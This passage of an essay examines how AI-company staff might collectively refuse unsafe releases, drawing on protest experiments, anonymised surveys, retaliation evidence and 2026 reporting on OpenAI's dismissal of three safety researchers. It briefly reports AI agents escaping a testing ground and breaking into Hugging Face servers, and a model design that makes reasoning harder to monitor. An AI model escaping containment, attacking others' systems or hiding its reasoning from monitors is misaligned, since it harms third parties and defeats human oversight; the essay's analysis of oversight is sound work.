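Their own behaviour moved in the opposite direction. The table shows how many of the 1,234 students who completed all three surveys said afterwards that they had marched. (The counts follow from the published percentages and group sizes.)

| Guess about others' plans | Heard the true figure | Did not hear it |
|---|---|---|
| Too low | 8 of 585 (1.4%) | 10 of 288 (3.5%) |
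| Too high | 18 of 248 (7.3%) | 1 of 113 (0.9%) |

Students became less likely to march when they learned that more people planned to go than they had thought, and more likely when they learned that fewer did. Economists call actions like these strategic substitutes, as opposed to the strategic complements of a stag hunt.

Only 37 students marched, so the size of the effect is uncertain. If three more of the students in the bottom right-hand cell had marched, the effect among those who guessed too high would have fallen from 6.4 percentage points to 3.7. The fall in turnout among those who guessed too low is only marginally significant. But the two groups contained different people, and their results agree. Two common survey problems would also have pushed the results the other way. Students told that a march is popular may think better of the cause or suspect that the researchers want them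 to go, and either should make them more likely to say they went.

Like Milgram's forecasters, many students did not act as they had expected. Although 17 per cent planned to march, only 3 per cent did. One possible reason is that Lam Wing-kee, a bookseller whom the mainland authorities had detained, was due to lead the march but withdrew that morning, fearing for his safety. A release team's plan to refuse could fail in the same way if a respected objector gave in.

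Cantoni and colleagues propose three reasons why a larger expected turnout kept people at home, though they regard their evidence for each as only suggestive. One is that a march may need just enough people to show that the movement is alive, which tempts students to free-ride. In line with this, more altruistic students were more likely to march, even after allowing for their political views. But no student could reasonably have thought that her attendance would decide whether a march of 26,000 people succeeded, and the researchers didn't ask whether anyone thought so. Perhaps the students were responding to a vaguer sense of being needed.

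Students also expected a larger march to be more likely to provoke a violent crackdown, though also more likely to succeed. Marching is stronger evidence of a person's convictions when few others do it. Some students marched after learning that fewer people planned to go than they had thought. Their friends were more strongly anti-authoritarian than other marchers' friends, so some of these students may have wanted to impress their friends.

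### Crowds that attract people

In Germany, the effect of a larger expected crowd depended on which side the crowd was on. In *Group Size and Protest Mobilization across Movements and Countermovements*, Hager, Hensel and colleagues recruited 1,464 people through Facebook before two protests by the far-right party Alternative für Deutschland (AfD), in Berlin in 2018 and Erfurt in 2019. Some supported the AfD and others the left-wing counter-protests. Each participant saw a randomly assigned high or low turnout forecast for each side. In Berlin the high forecast was 10,000 and the low one 5,000. Both came from sources familiar with the organisers, so the researchers could vary expectations without lying.

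As in Hong Kong, a high forecast for their own side made AfD supporters less likely to say that they would go, by 6.1 percentage points. It made left-wing supporters 5.8 points more likely to say so. The forecast for the opposing side had no detectable effect on either group. These results measure stated intentions, and there is little evidence about behaviour. The researchers asked people to send a photo of themselves at the protest, but few did so in Berlin and nobody did in Erfurt. The Berlin photos show the same pattern as the intentions on both sides, but only the increase on the left is statistically significant.

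Protesting together can also create ties that bring people back. Bursztyn, Cantoni and colleagues (2021), in *Persistent Political Engagement*, followed 849 students in Hong Kong through the marches of 2017 and 2018. They offered a random group HK$350 (about US$45) to help estimate the size of the 2017 crowd, which meant going to the march, but didn't correct anyone's beliefs. They also varied how many students in the same subject and year received the offer.

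The offer raised attendance in 2017 by about 10 percentage points, whether or not classmates had also received it. Students were not paid to go in 2018, and the offer's effect that year depended on how many classmates had received it. In classes where three-quarters of students had received the offer, those students were about 8 points more likely to march in 2018 than classmates who hadn't. The gap was about 3 points where half the class had received it, and there was no lasting increase where at most one student had. This last result is shaky because it comes from only about 20 of the 98 classes, with no more than one student in each who had received the offer.

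Having many classmates who marched in 2017 did not make students who had received no offer noticeably more likely to march in 2018, so going together seems to have made the difference. Students who had received the offer alongside many classmates also reported more new or closer friendships with politically active people.

Bursztyn and colleagues reconcile this with the earlier experiment by distinguishing friends from the wider crowd. A student learns from news about thousands of strangers whether she is needed at the march and how the police may react. A friend who is going makes the day more enjoyable and easier to organise, and may think less of her if she stays at home.

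The German results are harder to explain. Left-wing supporters had been to more protests, knew more people who went and were more likely to find protests fun. Berlin's clubs organised a procession with electronic music, and the counter-protest in Erfurt included a free pop concert, while the AfD offered speeches. In a later survey of the general population, 43 per cent said they would praise the Berlin counter-protesters. Only 20 per cent said they would praise the AfD's marchers, and 54 per cent said they would scorn them. A larger crowd attracts more publicity, which may appeal to people who expect praise and put off those who expect scorn.

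But supporters of an unpopular party could equally have felt safer in a larger crowd, and Hager and colleagues could then have used the same survey to explain the opposite result. They looked for these explanations after seeing the results, and the two movements differ in many other ways. The experiments show that news of support can encourage or discourage people, but they give much weaker evidence about why.

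### Which conditions a release team meets

A single engineer on a release team may be able to decide the outcome, whereas no single marcher could. As in the five-person example, learning that others will refuse can encourage her to join them or tempt her to free-ride, depending on how many refusals she already expected. The Hong Kong result is therefore most likely to recur in a team that already expects its refusal to succeed. If everyone on the team expects to refuse alone, the same news should make refusal more likely.

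Refusing together probably protects engineers more than marching together protected the marchers, because engineers are hard to replace all at once. But a manager might quietly excuse one engineer on grounds of conscience and see a refusal by ten as a challenge to her authority. The students similarly expected a large march to be riskier than a small one.

Colleagues on a release team also know one another, and most will find out who signed. The 2018 march suggests that engineers who have held up a release together may be more willing to do it again. Hearing that 200 people elsewhere in the company object may influence them less. Friendship can also discourage refusal, if the engineer's closest colleagues have spent a year on the product and want to ship it.

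Cantoni and colleagues expect news of a large turnout to discourage people mainly in long-running movements, where getting enough people onto the street is an achievement in itself. They think such news is more likely to encourage people in one-off confrontations that will either topple a ruler or fail. An override order for a particular model looks more like a one-off confrontation, unless the staff expect many more such orders.

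An engineer can also learn something about the danger from colleagues' intentions, whereas the Hong Kong students could learn little about the merits of their cause from classmates' plans. Among those who answered a direct question about the Chinese Communist Party, 92 per cent already had an unfavourable view of it. Because of this difference, learning that others plan to act is more likely to encourage people at work than it was in Hong Kong.

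News of support seems more likely to encourage a release team than to discourage it, at least when few people expect a refusal to succeed. But the marchers received their news from researchers, as a percentage or a forecast, rather than from a colleague who said "I intend to refuse" and might have been exaggerating. Accurate news can also disappoint people who overestimated their support. In Hong Kong, 361 of the 1,234 students had overestimated how many others planned to march, and an honest count could likewise show some engineers that they have less support than they thought.

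### Counting people who are afraid to answer

Announcing how many employees object to a release requires asking them first, and they may be afraid to answer honestly. Cantoni and colleagues checked whether students were hiding sensitive opinions by asking some of them directly and giving others a list of statements and asking only how many they agreed with. Researchers can use these totals to estimate support for a statement without knowing who supports it. The two methods gave similar estimates of support for Hong Kong's independence. But 22 per cent of students said directly that they supported violence in pursuit of political rights, and the estimate from the lists was 17 percentage points higher.

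Another way to protect people is to add random noise to their answers. Peeters, Lensvelt-Mulders and Lasthuizen (2019), in *A Note on a Simple and Practical Randomized Response Framework*, trace this method, known as randomised response, to a statistician named Warner. It became the basis for a family of surveys. In a typical version, the respondent rolls a die in private and says "yes" regardless of the truth if it lands on six, so nobody else can tell whether her "yes" is truthful.

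Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations*, tested a different version, called hard garbling, on workers at a Bangladeshi clothing manufacturer. Each worker answers the question directly, and the computer changes a random share of the "no" answers to "yes". Workers with nothing to report don't have to say anything incriminating, and those who do report something can later claim the computer changed their answer.

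Suppose a company surveys 100 workers, 10 report harassment, and the computer changes 20 per cent (an illustrative figure) of the "no" answers to "yes". The computer changes about 18 of the 90 "no" answers, so it records about 28 complaints in total. If *t* is the proportion of workers who really said "yes", *g* is the proportion of "no" answers that the computer changes and *r* is the proportion of recorded complaints, then *r* = *t* + *g*(1 − *t*). Rearranging gives *t* = (*r* − *g*)/(1 − *g*). In this example, *t* is (0.28 − 0.20)/0.80, or 10 per cent, so the company can recover the total without knowing who complained.

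A supervisor who obtains the records sees 28 names, but only 10 of those workers complained. According to *Respondent privacy and estimation efficiency in randomized response surveys* (2013), statisticians measure the privacy of such surveys by the chance that a person belongs to the sensitive group, given her recorded answer. The next table gives this chance for different numbers of real complaints, with the same 20 per cent noise.

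| Real complaints among 100 workers | False complaints added, on average | Complaints recorded | Chance that a recorded complaint is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 19.6 | 21.6 | 9% |
| 10 | 18 | 28 | 36% |
| 50 | 10 | 60 | 83% |

The noise in recorded complaints protects people best when few others complain, which is when they need it most. If half the workers complain, a recorded complaint is probably real, so the noise offers less protection, but a company can't easily fire half its workforce.

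The noise also makes the total less certain. If the computer gives each "no" a separate one-in-five chance of becoming a "yes", the number of false complaints will often differ from 18 by four or more. The estimate in the example could easily be 5 or 15 instead of 10. Changing exactly 18 of the 90 answers removes this error, but the computer then has to wait until everyone has answered. With 10,000 workers the error hardly matters, because the estimate would usually fall within half a percentage point of the truth.

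The method greatly increased reports of harassment in the factories. The manufacturer had more than 25,000 workers, according to J-PAL, a research network that runs randomised trials. J-PAL adds that people believe harassment is widespread in the industry, although workers rarely report it. The researchers telephoned 2,245 workers and asked about their direct supervisors, according to VoxDev, a website on development economics. They randomly assigned workers to answer either directly or with the protection of noise. With noise, reports of physical harassment rose by 290 per cent, from 1.5 to about 5.9 per cent of workers. Reports of sexual harassment rose by 271 per cent, from 1.8 to about 6.7 per cent, and reports of threatening behaviour by 45 per cent, from 9.9 to about 14.4 per cent.

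Some of the additional reports may be false. Noise protects workers who invent complaints as well as those who tell the truth, and protection encouraged unfounded reports in the Hamburg whistleblowing experiment. In the factories, reports of all three kinds of mistreatment rose by between four and five percentage points. The rises may be similar because about as many workers had been afraid to report each kind, or because a few said "yes" to everything once it was safe. But the workers had no obvious reason to lie, and fear of their supervisors explains the results at least as well.

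Boudreau and colleagues found that two other ways of reassuring workers had no significant overall effect. One was building rapport before the sensitive questions. The other was leaving out which team a worker belonged to, which also prevented the researchers from calculating figures for each team.

Noise would be more useful for a survey of a whole AI company than for one release team. If one member of a five-person team objects and the computer changes each "no" with probability 20 per cent, there is a 59 per cent chance that it adds at least one false objection. Neither a manager nor the objector's colleagues could reliably tell one objector from two. The factory survey also covered things that had already happened to the workers, whereas an engineer would be stating what she intends to do. Noise can hide her opinion only until the day of the launch, when refusing to sign would reveal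 it.

Workers also influence one another, which a survey that randomises individuals can't easily measure. Evidence for Action's *Whistleblowing and Worker Well-being* describes a trial in the same industry that randomises whole factories and surveys workers by phone over 12 months. A similar trial in other companies could test whether employees speak up more when they know all their coworkers have the same protection.

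Even an accurate company-wide figure might not show an employee whether the people whose support she most needs share her concern. Boudreau and colleagues found that harassment was widespread in the factories but victims were often isolated within their teams. An engineer could likewise learn that hundreds of people at her company share her worry about a release, yet be the only one worried among the five people who must approve it.

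## How employers respond to visible dissenters

An engineer who tells her colleagues that a release worries her may learn which of them agree, but her manager can also identify her more easily as a dissenter. Once he knows about her objection, he can concede, answer with reasons, ignore it, buy her off or punish her.

Outsiders can't always tell how a company has responded to dissent. In July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a testing ground and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a hub for AI developers, the Associated Press reported. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) describes a letter from House Democrats that relays a New York Times account of an earlier warning. Months before the escape, two employees had told executives that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models in testing, and the executives had replied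 that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. The executives gave a reason, but if the monitoring stayed as it was, the employees gained little more than they would have from no reply.

An employer that buys off a dissenter can appear to be making a concession. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said he had complained internally that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the risks of AI systems, would not get enough access to investigate the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI allowed METR a limited inquiry and put Korbak on the team that worked with it, according to *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report reprinted by Hindustan Times. This looks more like a partial concession than a way to keep a critic busy, because the role gave Korbak more opportunity to press his complaint.

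Employers can punish dissenters in much milder ways than dismissal. A manager can write a bad performance review, cancel a project or stop inviting someone to meetings. Managers also do these things for ordinary reasons, so an employee will find it harder to prove that a bad review was a punishment. Cancelling a project also hurts everyone else who worked on it, which may turn the dissenter's colleagues against her.

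### Showing that harm is retaliation

A claim of targeted retaliation requires evidence that the employer knew the employee had dissented, that she was harmed afterward, and that the employer did not harm similar employees who stayed silent.

Harm to a dissenter counts as retaliation only if the person who caused it knew about the dissent. A director who closes a department may never have heard of the objector in it, although the manager who suggested closing it may have. The harm must also come after the dissent. An engineer who starts to object when she already expects to lose her job can't blame the loss on her objection.

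It is hardest to show that dissenters fare worse than similar employees who stay silent. Suppose that an employer harms a proportion *d* of known dissenters and a proportion *s* of silent employees. If the two groups are otherwise alike, dissent accounts for (*d* − *s*)/*d* of the harm to the dissenters. In the Hamburg experiment, employers who neither gained nor lost by a dismissal dismissed 77 per cent of whistleblowers and 18 per cent of silent employees, so reporting accounts for about three-quarters of those whistleblowers' dismissals. These figures don't show which whistleblowers would have lost their jobs anyway, and in a real company the accused manager is usually dealing with one or two people, too few to estimate these proportions.

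Deciding who counts as similar is also difficult. A researcher who works with outside safety groups has more chances to break a confidentiality rule than a colleague who never talks to outsiders. If the company dismisses her for breaking one, the comparison should be with someone who handled information the same way but had not objected to anything.

An employer can punish real violations and still be retaliating. Suppose that 30 of a company's 100 engineers break its rules by using an unapproved messaging app. Managers inspect the phones of the ten most outspoken critics, find the app on three and dismiss those three engineers. The other 27 users keep their jobs because nobody inspected their phones. To rule out retaliation, the employer has to show how it chose whom to investigate, as well as prove the violations.

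### What workplace studies can show

Researchers have looked for retaliation against dissenters in several kinds of data, but most of these data make it hard to find a suitable comparison. *The Risks and Rewards of Speaking Up* (Burris, 2012) found that managers rated employees who challenged existing practice as worse performers than employees who spoke up in support of it. Low ratings can affect pay and promotion, so dissent may commonly harm careers in this way. But the study compared two ways of speaking up, and the challengers might have been rated no better if they had kept quiet. Managers who resented criticism may have noticed faults they would otherwise have overlooked, or the challengers may have done their jobs less well.

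Another approach is to trace what happened to people who exposed wrongdoing, as Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010) did for large American companies in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* Most of the employees whose names became public lost their jobs, left under pressure or had their responsibilities changed. In these cases the harm is serious and the employer certainly knew who had spoken out, but there is no matching group of colleagues who stayed silent.

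Studies of famous whistleblowers also miss the objectors nobody heard about. Suppose 100 employees object, managers satisfy or ignore 90 of them without further consequences, and the remaining ten go public. If eight of those ten lose their jobs, a study of public cases will find a job-loss rate of 80 per cent, while the rate among all objectors is 8 per cent. An engineer deciding whether to raise a concern with her manager needs the lower figure, but the higher one is closer to her situation if she is deciding whether to call a journalist.

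Fictitious job applications allow a fairer comparison. Researchers send employers applications that differ only in whether they signal support for a trade union, randomly choose which version each employer receives, and count the replies. Because the choice is random, a difference in replies that is too large to be luck must come from the signal. But the recruiter has never met the applicant, so he can't feel betrayed by her, and he loses almost nothing by rejecting her. The method is also of little use for studying small professions, where a hiring manager can call one of the candidate's former colleagues.

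In the United States, a worker who believes her employer dismissed her for supporting a union can file a charge with the National Labor Relations Board, and researchers can count the charges filed during union drives. The count can be too high because some charges are unfounded, or too low because many workers don't file, either because they don't know they can or because they want a reference from the employer. Union drives, unlike whistleblowing, resemble collective refusal in that a manager who dismisses the leading organiser may hope to frighten the rest.

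People who openly challenge their managers probably tend to suffer for it, but this evidence doesn't give a rate that could be applied to an AI company. Experienced AI researchers are hard to replace and easily find other jobs, which should protect them. But they also handle very valuable secrets, so their employers have more reason to watch them and can more easily find a rule they have broken.

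### Protests at Google and Microsoft

Google dismissed dozens of employees in April 2024 after sit-ins at its offices over a cloud-computing contract with the Israeli government. In 2025 Microsoft dismissed several employees who had protested against the Israeli military's use of its products, some by interrupting company events and others by occupying an executive's office. Both companies said they dismissed the employees for their conduct, not their opinions.

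The companies knew who the protesters were, and nobody disputes the harm. Comparing the protesters with colleagues who stayed at their desks would prove little, because most employers would discipline someone who occupied an office for any cause. A more useful comparison would be with staff who expressed the same opinion only in emails or meetings. Organisers claimed that some of the people Google dismissed had been bystanders. Google denied this and said it had confirmed that everyone it dismissed was involved. If the organisers were right, Google punished some people for being near the protest or sympathising with it, which is much closer to retaliation for dissent.

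Refusing to sign a release form is conduct, even though it doesn't involve occupying anyone's office, so an employer could call an engineer's refusal a failure to do her job. That defence would be weak if the company had asked her to judge for herself whether the system was safe, because her approval would mean little if she were not allowed to withhold it.

### Leaving OpenAI in 2024

In May 2024, reporters revealed that OpenAI had asked departing employees, not just known dissenters, to promise never to criticise the company, and that those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. According to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*, Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, said he had given up equity to stay free to criticise the company. After the reports, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised, and the company dropped the terms.

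Terms that apply to everyone who leaves are not targeted retaliation as defined here. They could still deter criticism as effectively as targeted retaliation, since employees would know in advance what they might lose by speaking out. They also made it harder for remaining staff to learn why others had left, because a researcher who left over safety and signed the agreement could not publicly give that reason.

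Eight people known for their concerns about AI safety had recently left OpenAI by then, according to Transformer. Most had resigned, including William Saunders, who told the Senate that he had lost faith in the company's ability to make responsible decisions on its own about artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people at most kinds of work (Saunders, 2024). But OpenAI had reportedly dismissed two, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information.

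Aschenbrenner disputed this, saying he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. He also claimed that the leak was a pretext and that OpenAI dismissed him for taking security concerns to the board. His account meets the test's requirements of knowledge and harm, but to meet the remaining requirement he would need to identify a colleague who shared a similar document, did not complain to the board and kept his job.

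OpenAI told reporters in June 2024 that it had an anonymous "integrity hotline", according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). Such a hotline would protect an employee by hiding her identity, so it does nothing for someone whose managers already know her views. Senator Schatz's office wrote to OpenAI, noting that the company required its suppliers to have strict policies against retaliation and asking whether it followed such policies itself.

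### Three dismissals in October 2026

On 1 October 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had parted ways with Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, all members of its safety staff. None of them had refused a task, so their case is evidence of how an AI company treats visible dissenters, not of how it treats employees who refuse.

All three wanted people to remain able to monitor AI models' reasoning. Many models write it out in a "chain of thought" before they answer, and researchers can read this for signs of harmful plans. In 2025, before joining OpenAI, Balesni and Korbak led a paper that called for preserving this ability. Wang and leaders from several AI companies were among the co-authors. By the summer of 2026, they feared that new designs would let models do more of their reasoning without writing it down.

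OpenAI's flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, uses one such technique. Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem* explains that the model sends information from later layers of the network back to earlier ones, so it can compute for longer before it writes anything. OpenAI's documentation acknowledged that this made the model substantially harder for people to monitor. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said he shared the worry but that the company had not gone far in this direction.

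The technology site The Information published an article about the technique on 1 September, and within weeks OpenAI opened an inquiry into the leak. Its security team called in the three researchers, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. Balesni said the investigators named Ryan Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. Greenblatt was then chief scientist of Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, and METR had hired him to help analyse the Hugging Face attack. The investigators saw that some of the researchers had set their Signal messages with him to disappear. A week later, OpenAI summoned the three to separate meetings, all at 2 p.m., and dismissed them. Greenblatt denies leaking anything.

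The researchers say OpenAI gave each of them a different reason. The table combines their public posts, their joint letter of 8 October, and what they told The Wall Street Journal later that month.

| | Work at OpenAI | Reason OpenAI gave, by the researcher's account | The researcher's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balesni | Building agreement between companies to keep AI reasoning monitorable | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations, which he took to imply a leak | He had permission to talk to Greenblatt about the proposal and removed company secrets before sharing it |
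| Korbak | Main technical contact for METR's inquiry | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job |
| Wang | Programme manager on the safety team | Repeatedly accessing an executive's email | OpenAI gave her access for recruiting and did not remove it when she asked; she opened one sensitive email by mistake and reported it at once |

All three deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company and say they never received a written explanation. They believe OpenAI dismissed them for their work on safety. Korbak had spent months warning that the company was losing its ability to monitor AI agents, and he wrote in a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) that he thought this was why he was fired. According to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*,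 the three also wrote that they had dealt with outside groups in coordination with board members and senior executives.

OpenAI rejects this account. It said on 9 October that a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and a significant breach of trust beyond what the letter described. In the same statement, printed in full in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company said it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns, promised to remain extremely forgiving of good-faith mistakes, and said it generally keeps employment matters private. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* reports that OpenAI also told reporters that each of the three had broken its policies more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work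 with an outside evaluation group.

### Applying the test

OpenAI knew about the dissent. Balesni had posted a link to Greenblatt's proposal in an internal channel that included Pachocki, and had discussed his own version with a board member. The three had also spoken out in public, and the blogger thezvi collected some of their posts in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*. Korbak had written that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did but very happy that he was allowed to say so. Balesni had put the chance that AI would kill everyone at above 10 per cent. OpenAI's statement praised the three for their willingness to speak up.

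The harm is equally clear. The timing of the dismissals fits either account, because they followed both the leak and a month of public argument about Astra's reasoning. But the researchers had been objecting for much longer than that, and OpenAI had apparently tolerated it. It had even trusted Korbak with the METR inquiry. This suggests that something changed in September, and the leak is an obvious candidate.

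The security team also questioned other people, but nobody has published who they were, what the investigators found on their phones or whether they kept their jobs, so their treatment can't be compared with that of the dismissed employees. If some of them had sent disappearing messages to outsiders, had never criticised the company and kept their jobs, that would be strong evidence of retaliation. OpenAI's account would look better if outspoken colleagues with clean records stayed. Korbak said that disappearing messages were standard security practice throughout Silicon Valley, which would mean that many OpenAI employees used them. The company replied that it had not approved Signal, but that using it was not the only reason for the dismissals.

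OpenAI's explanation is plausible in general terms. Details of a model's design are valuable, and OpenAI's main rival, Anthropic, also guards them. When Anthropic announced that METR's staff would get access similar to an employee's, it told its own employees to share information with them but excluded model architectures because of the risk of leaks. A company that suspected three people of passing on such details could want to remove them regardless of their views on safety.

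OpenAI has not said what they did. Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, argues that the reasons looked like pretexts because they were weak and differed from person to person, and because the company then pointed to a bigger breach that it wouldn't describe. The differences alone don't prove much, since three people can break three different rules. Wang's case is harder to explain. She says the only reason she heard was her access to the executive's email, yet a spokeswoman later told The Wall Street Journal that the company had no problem with the access itself. OpenAI may have objected to something Wang did with the email, but she says she shared its contents with nobody.

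The researchers' statements also appear inconsistent. Korbak wrote on 8 October that he had received no details of what he had done wrong. Later that month, he and Balesni said that OpenAI's leaders had cited disappearing messages as a reason. He may have meant that the leaders never identified a particular message, which would make the statements consistent, but the first gave readers less to weigh against him.

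OpenAI's denial is little help in deciding between the two. As Understanding AI points out, a company that had dismissed people for raising concerns would have strong reasons not to admit it, and an innocent employer would deny it too. OpenAI's silence about details is nearly as uninformative, since even thezvi, who is critical of the company, accepts that an employer with good grounds for a dismissal may have legal and ethical reasons to keep them private.

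The dismissals may also have been neither justified nor intended as punishment for dissent. Investigators looking for the source of a story about hidden reasoning would naturally suspect the people who had complained most about hidden reasoning, and might then read innocent conduct as guilty. Balesni said that part of him hoped for something like this, "a badly executed investigation mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep", according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*. In that case the three would have kept their jobs if they had stayed silent, although nobody had set out to punish them. Whether this is retaliation depends on whether the word requires a motive, but the difference would probably not matter to a colleague deciding whether to speak up.

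On the public evidence, the dismissals meet the knowledge and harm requirements, but the comparison remains unresolved. This evidence is enough to justify an independent inquiry, but not to reach a verdict.

### What happened by December

In a letter dated 29 October, Representative Greg Casar of Texas and 19 other House Democrats asked OpenAI what the three had shared, with whom, and why that was grounds for dismissal. They also asked whether the company had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups, and asked Altman to promise not to dismiss whistleblowers who share safety information. They set a deadline of 13 November, but OpenAI does not appear to have published a reply.

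OpenAI acted on part of what the researchers wanted. A research leader told staff in a memo that the company strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations, which included bringing in outside safety assessors. On 16 November it signed agreements with four organisations, including METR. Altman had promised in September to match Anthropic's plan to give evaluators access like an employee's, but thezvi argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the agreements fall well short of that. The assessments are brief, the assessors cannot read the company's internal chat, and OpenAI limits whom they may talk to. All three researchers saw the agreements as a retreat from Altman's promise. However, OpenAI did not use their dismissal as an excuse to stop working with METR, as they had feared it would.

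An employer can therefore concede a point and still get rid of the people who made it. Colleagues who see this might conclude that objecting works, or that they should leave it to someone else.

California's attorney general also sued OpenAI in November, but the suit concerns its alleged failure to contain the systems that attacked Hugging Face, according to TheWrap's *Sam Altman Says He Doesn't Know if Anthropic's AI Development Is Safe*. OpenAI disputes the allegations. Nothing in the reports of the case suggests it will establish why the company dismissed the researchers.

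### The fear that a dismissal causes

Whether colleagues are frightened depends on what they think happened. They can be frightened by a justified dismissal if they don't know it was justified, or remain calm about retaliation if they believe the official explanation. Fear among colleagues therefore needs evidence separate from the evidence about whether the employer retaliated.

Employees can become less willing to refuse even when they think their managers probably don't punish dissent. In the example of the two engineers whose joint refusal would stop a release, each had to be 60 per cent sure that the other would refuse before refusing herself. Suppose one of them now thinks there is an even chance that her managers punish dissent, and that punishment would raise her loss from refusing alone from 3 to 10. Her expected loss from refusing alone is then 6.5, and she needs to be 76 per cent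 sure that the other engineer will refuse. If she puts the chance of punishment at only one in four, she still needs to be 70 per cent sure.

Evidence of fear at OpenAI comes mostly from the people it dismissed. Korbak said former colleagues had told them they were now afraid to talk to third parties and raise safety concerns. In their letter, the three blamed this fear on the abruptness of the dismissals and the way the company had talked about them, according to Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*. Wang wrote that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups "could be next, without being told why". The dismissed employees are in a good position to hear about such fear, but they also have an interest in reporting it, and frightened employees are unlikely to confirm it in public. Thezvi observed that people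 still at OpenAI had not commented on the dispute. Their silence could be due to fear, loyalty or ignorance of the facts.

The dismissals did not silence everyone, judging by the sources who spoke to Mills for her November article. But those sources were anonymous, and fear could even have increased their number if employees who would once have raised a concern in a meeting decided that talking to a journalist was safer. Measuring the dismissals' effect would require comparing how many safety objections staff raised internally before and after October, and OpenAI has not published those figures. Even a fall would be hard to interpret, because the company paused some of its riskiest work in the autumn and staff may have had less to object to.

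The inquiry could make collective refusal harder even if nobody is afraid of objecting. In Cason and Mui's experiments, messages helped responders resist together when the leader couldn't read them. Engineers who want to tell each other "I intend to refuse" would naturally use their own phones, and OpenAI's staff now know that investigators may ask them to unlock theirs. Deleting the messages may not help, since the company's leaders treated disappearing messages as grounds for dismissal, according to Balesni and Korbak.

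OpenAI could reduce the fear without reopening the case by setting out how employees may work with outside safety groups, as the three researchers asked. Employees would then not have to guess where the limits are. Under Anthropic's rule about METR, for example, an employee can tell that she may discuss a failed safety test but not a model's architecture. Clear rules also make selective punishment easier to spot, because colleagues can see when a manager enforces a rule only against critics.

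Promises to tolerate dissent are less convincing than actions. Thezvi argues that OpenAI would have expressed support for open discussion whether or not it meant it, so staff need a signal that is hard to fake. The company could, for example, promote a prominent critic, or let an independent investigator see the evidence against the three and publish a conclusion.

Wang worried that employees would be too afraid to tell the outside assessors what was really going on. Apollo Research, one of the four assessors, will spend four months inside OpenAI with a team of six. Under its agreement, Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. An engineer who tells Apollo about an ignored warning may therefore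 not see it in the report, and OpenAI may still be able to work out who reported it when Apollo asks for confirmation.

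## Collective action by staff at AI companies

Staff at AI companies have acted together several times since 2018, usually by signing a letter. Some cases came closer to collective refusal than others, depending on what the staff demanded, whether they threatened to refuse or leave, who could see their names, how many joined and what the leaders did.

| Case | Demand | Threat | Who could see the names | How many | What the leaders did |
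|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google staff, letter on Project Maven, 2018 | Leave a military AI project | None in the letter, though some staff resigned | Colleagues and managers | About 3,000 | Chose not to renew the contract |
| Google cloud engineers, 2018 | Drop a security feature for military work | Refused the task | Their managers | A small group | Reportedly postponed the feature |
| OpenAI staff, November 2023 | The board's resignation | To leave | The board and colleagues | Most of the company | Gave way within days |
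| "Right to Warn", June 2024 | Protection for critics | None | The public, but current OpenAI staff were anonymous | About a dozen | Defended the company's record |
| Google staff, two petitions on Pentagon work, 2026 | Limits on military use, then no classified work | None reported | Partly unclear | About 250, then over 600 | Signed the deal |
| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | An international framework for slowing AI development | None | The public, for many signers | Over 1,200 | Endorsed the petition |

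### Project Maven

Google's part in Project Maven, a US Defense Department programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, became public in March 2018. *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) reports that 3,000 employees signed an open letter against it in April. In June Google announced that it would not renew the contract and published principles for its use of AI. In October it dropped out of the bidding for JEDI, the department's $10 billion cloud-computing contract.

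Belfield attributes successes like this largely to the shortage of AI specialists, who could earn $300,000 to $500,000 a year with little or no industry experience. A letter from such people is an implicit threat, because managers can guess that some of the signers will leave if they lose. But most of the 3,000 signers had probably never worked on Maven, so they could object to the project or resign over it, but had no work on it to refuse.

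Early in 2018, a small group of engineers in Google's cloud division reportedly refused to build an "air gap", a security feature that isolates sensitive computers from other networks and would have helped Google win military contracts. Managers reportedly postponed the feature. This is the nearest thing to collective refusal in the history of AI companies, since the engineers withheld a specific piece of work and kept their jobs. However, they objected to military work itself rather than to an unsafe system. It is also unclear whether any of them refused because the others did, or whether each had decided before talking to the rest.

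The employees' victory over Maven did not last. Within months of the Maven decision, two employees circulated a letter against a censored search engine for China, and complained that organising against each new project was "unsustainable ethics whack-a-mole". In February 2025 Google removed its promise not to develop AI for weapons, according to Mint's *Why Google DeepMind workers in UK are trying to unionise*. Maven itself continued without Google, and the US military has reportedly used it for targeting in the Iran war, according to Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech*.

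### The letter that brought back Sam Altman

In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman over concerns about his candour. Most of the staff signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Altman returned within days and the board got new members, according to *OpenAI insiders warn of ‘reckless’ race for dominance*, a New York Times report reprinted in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser.

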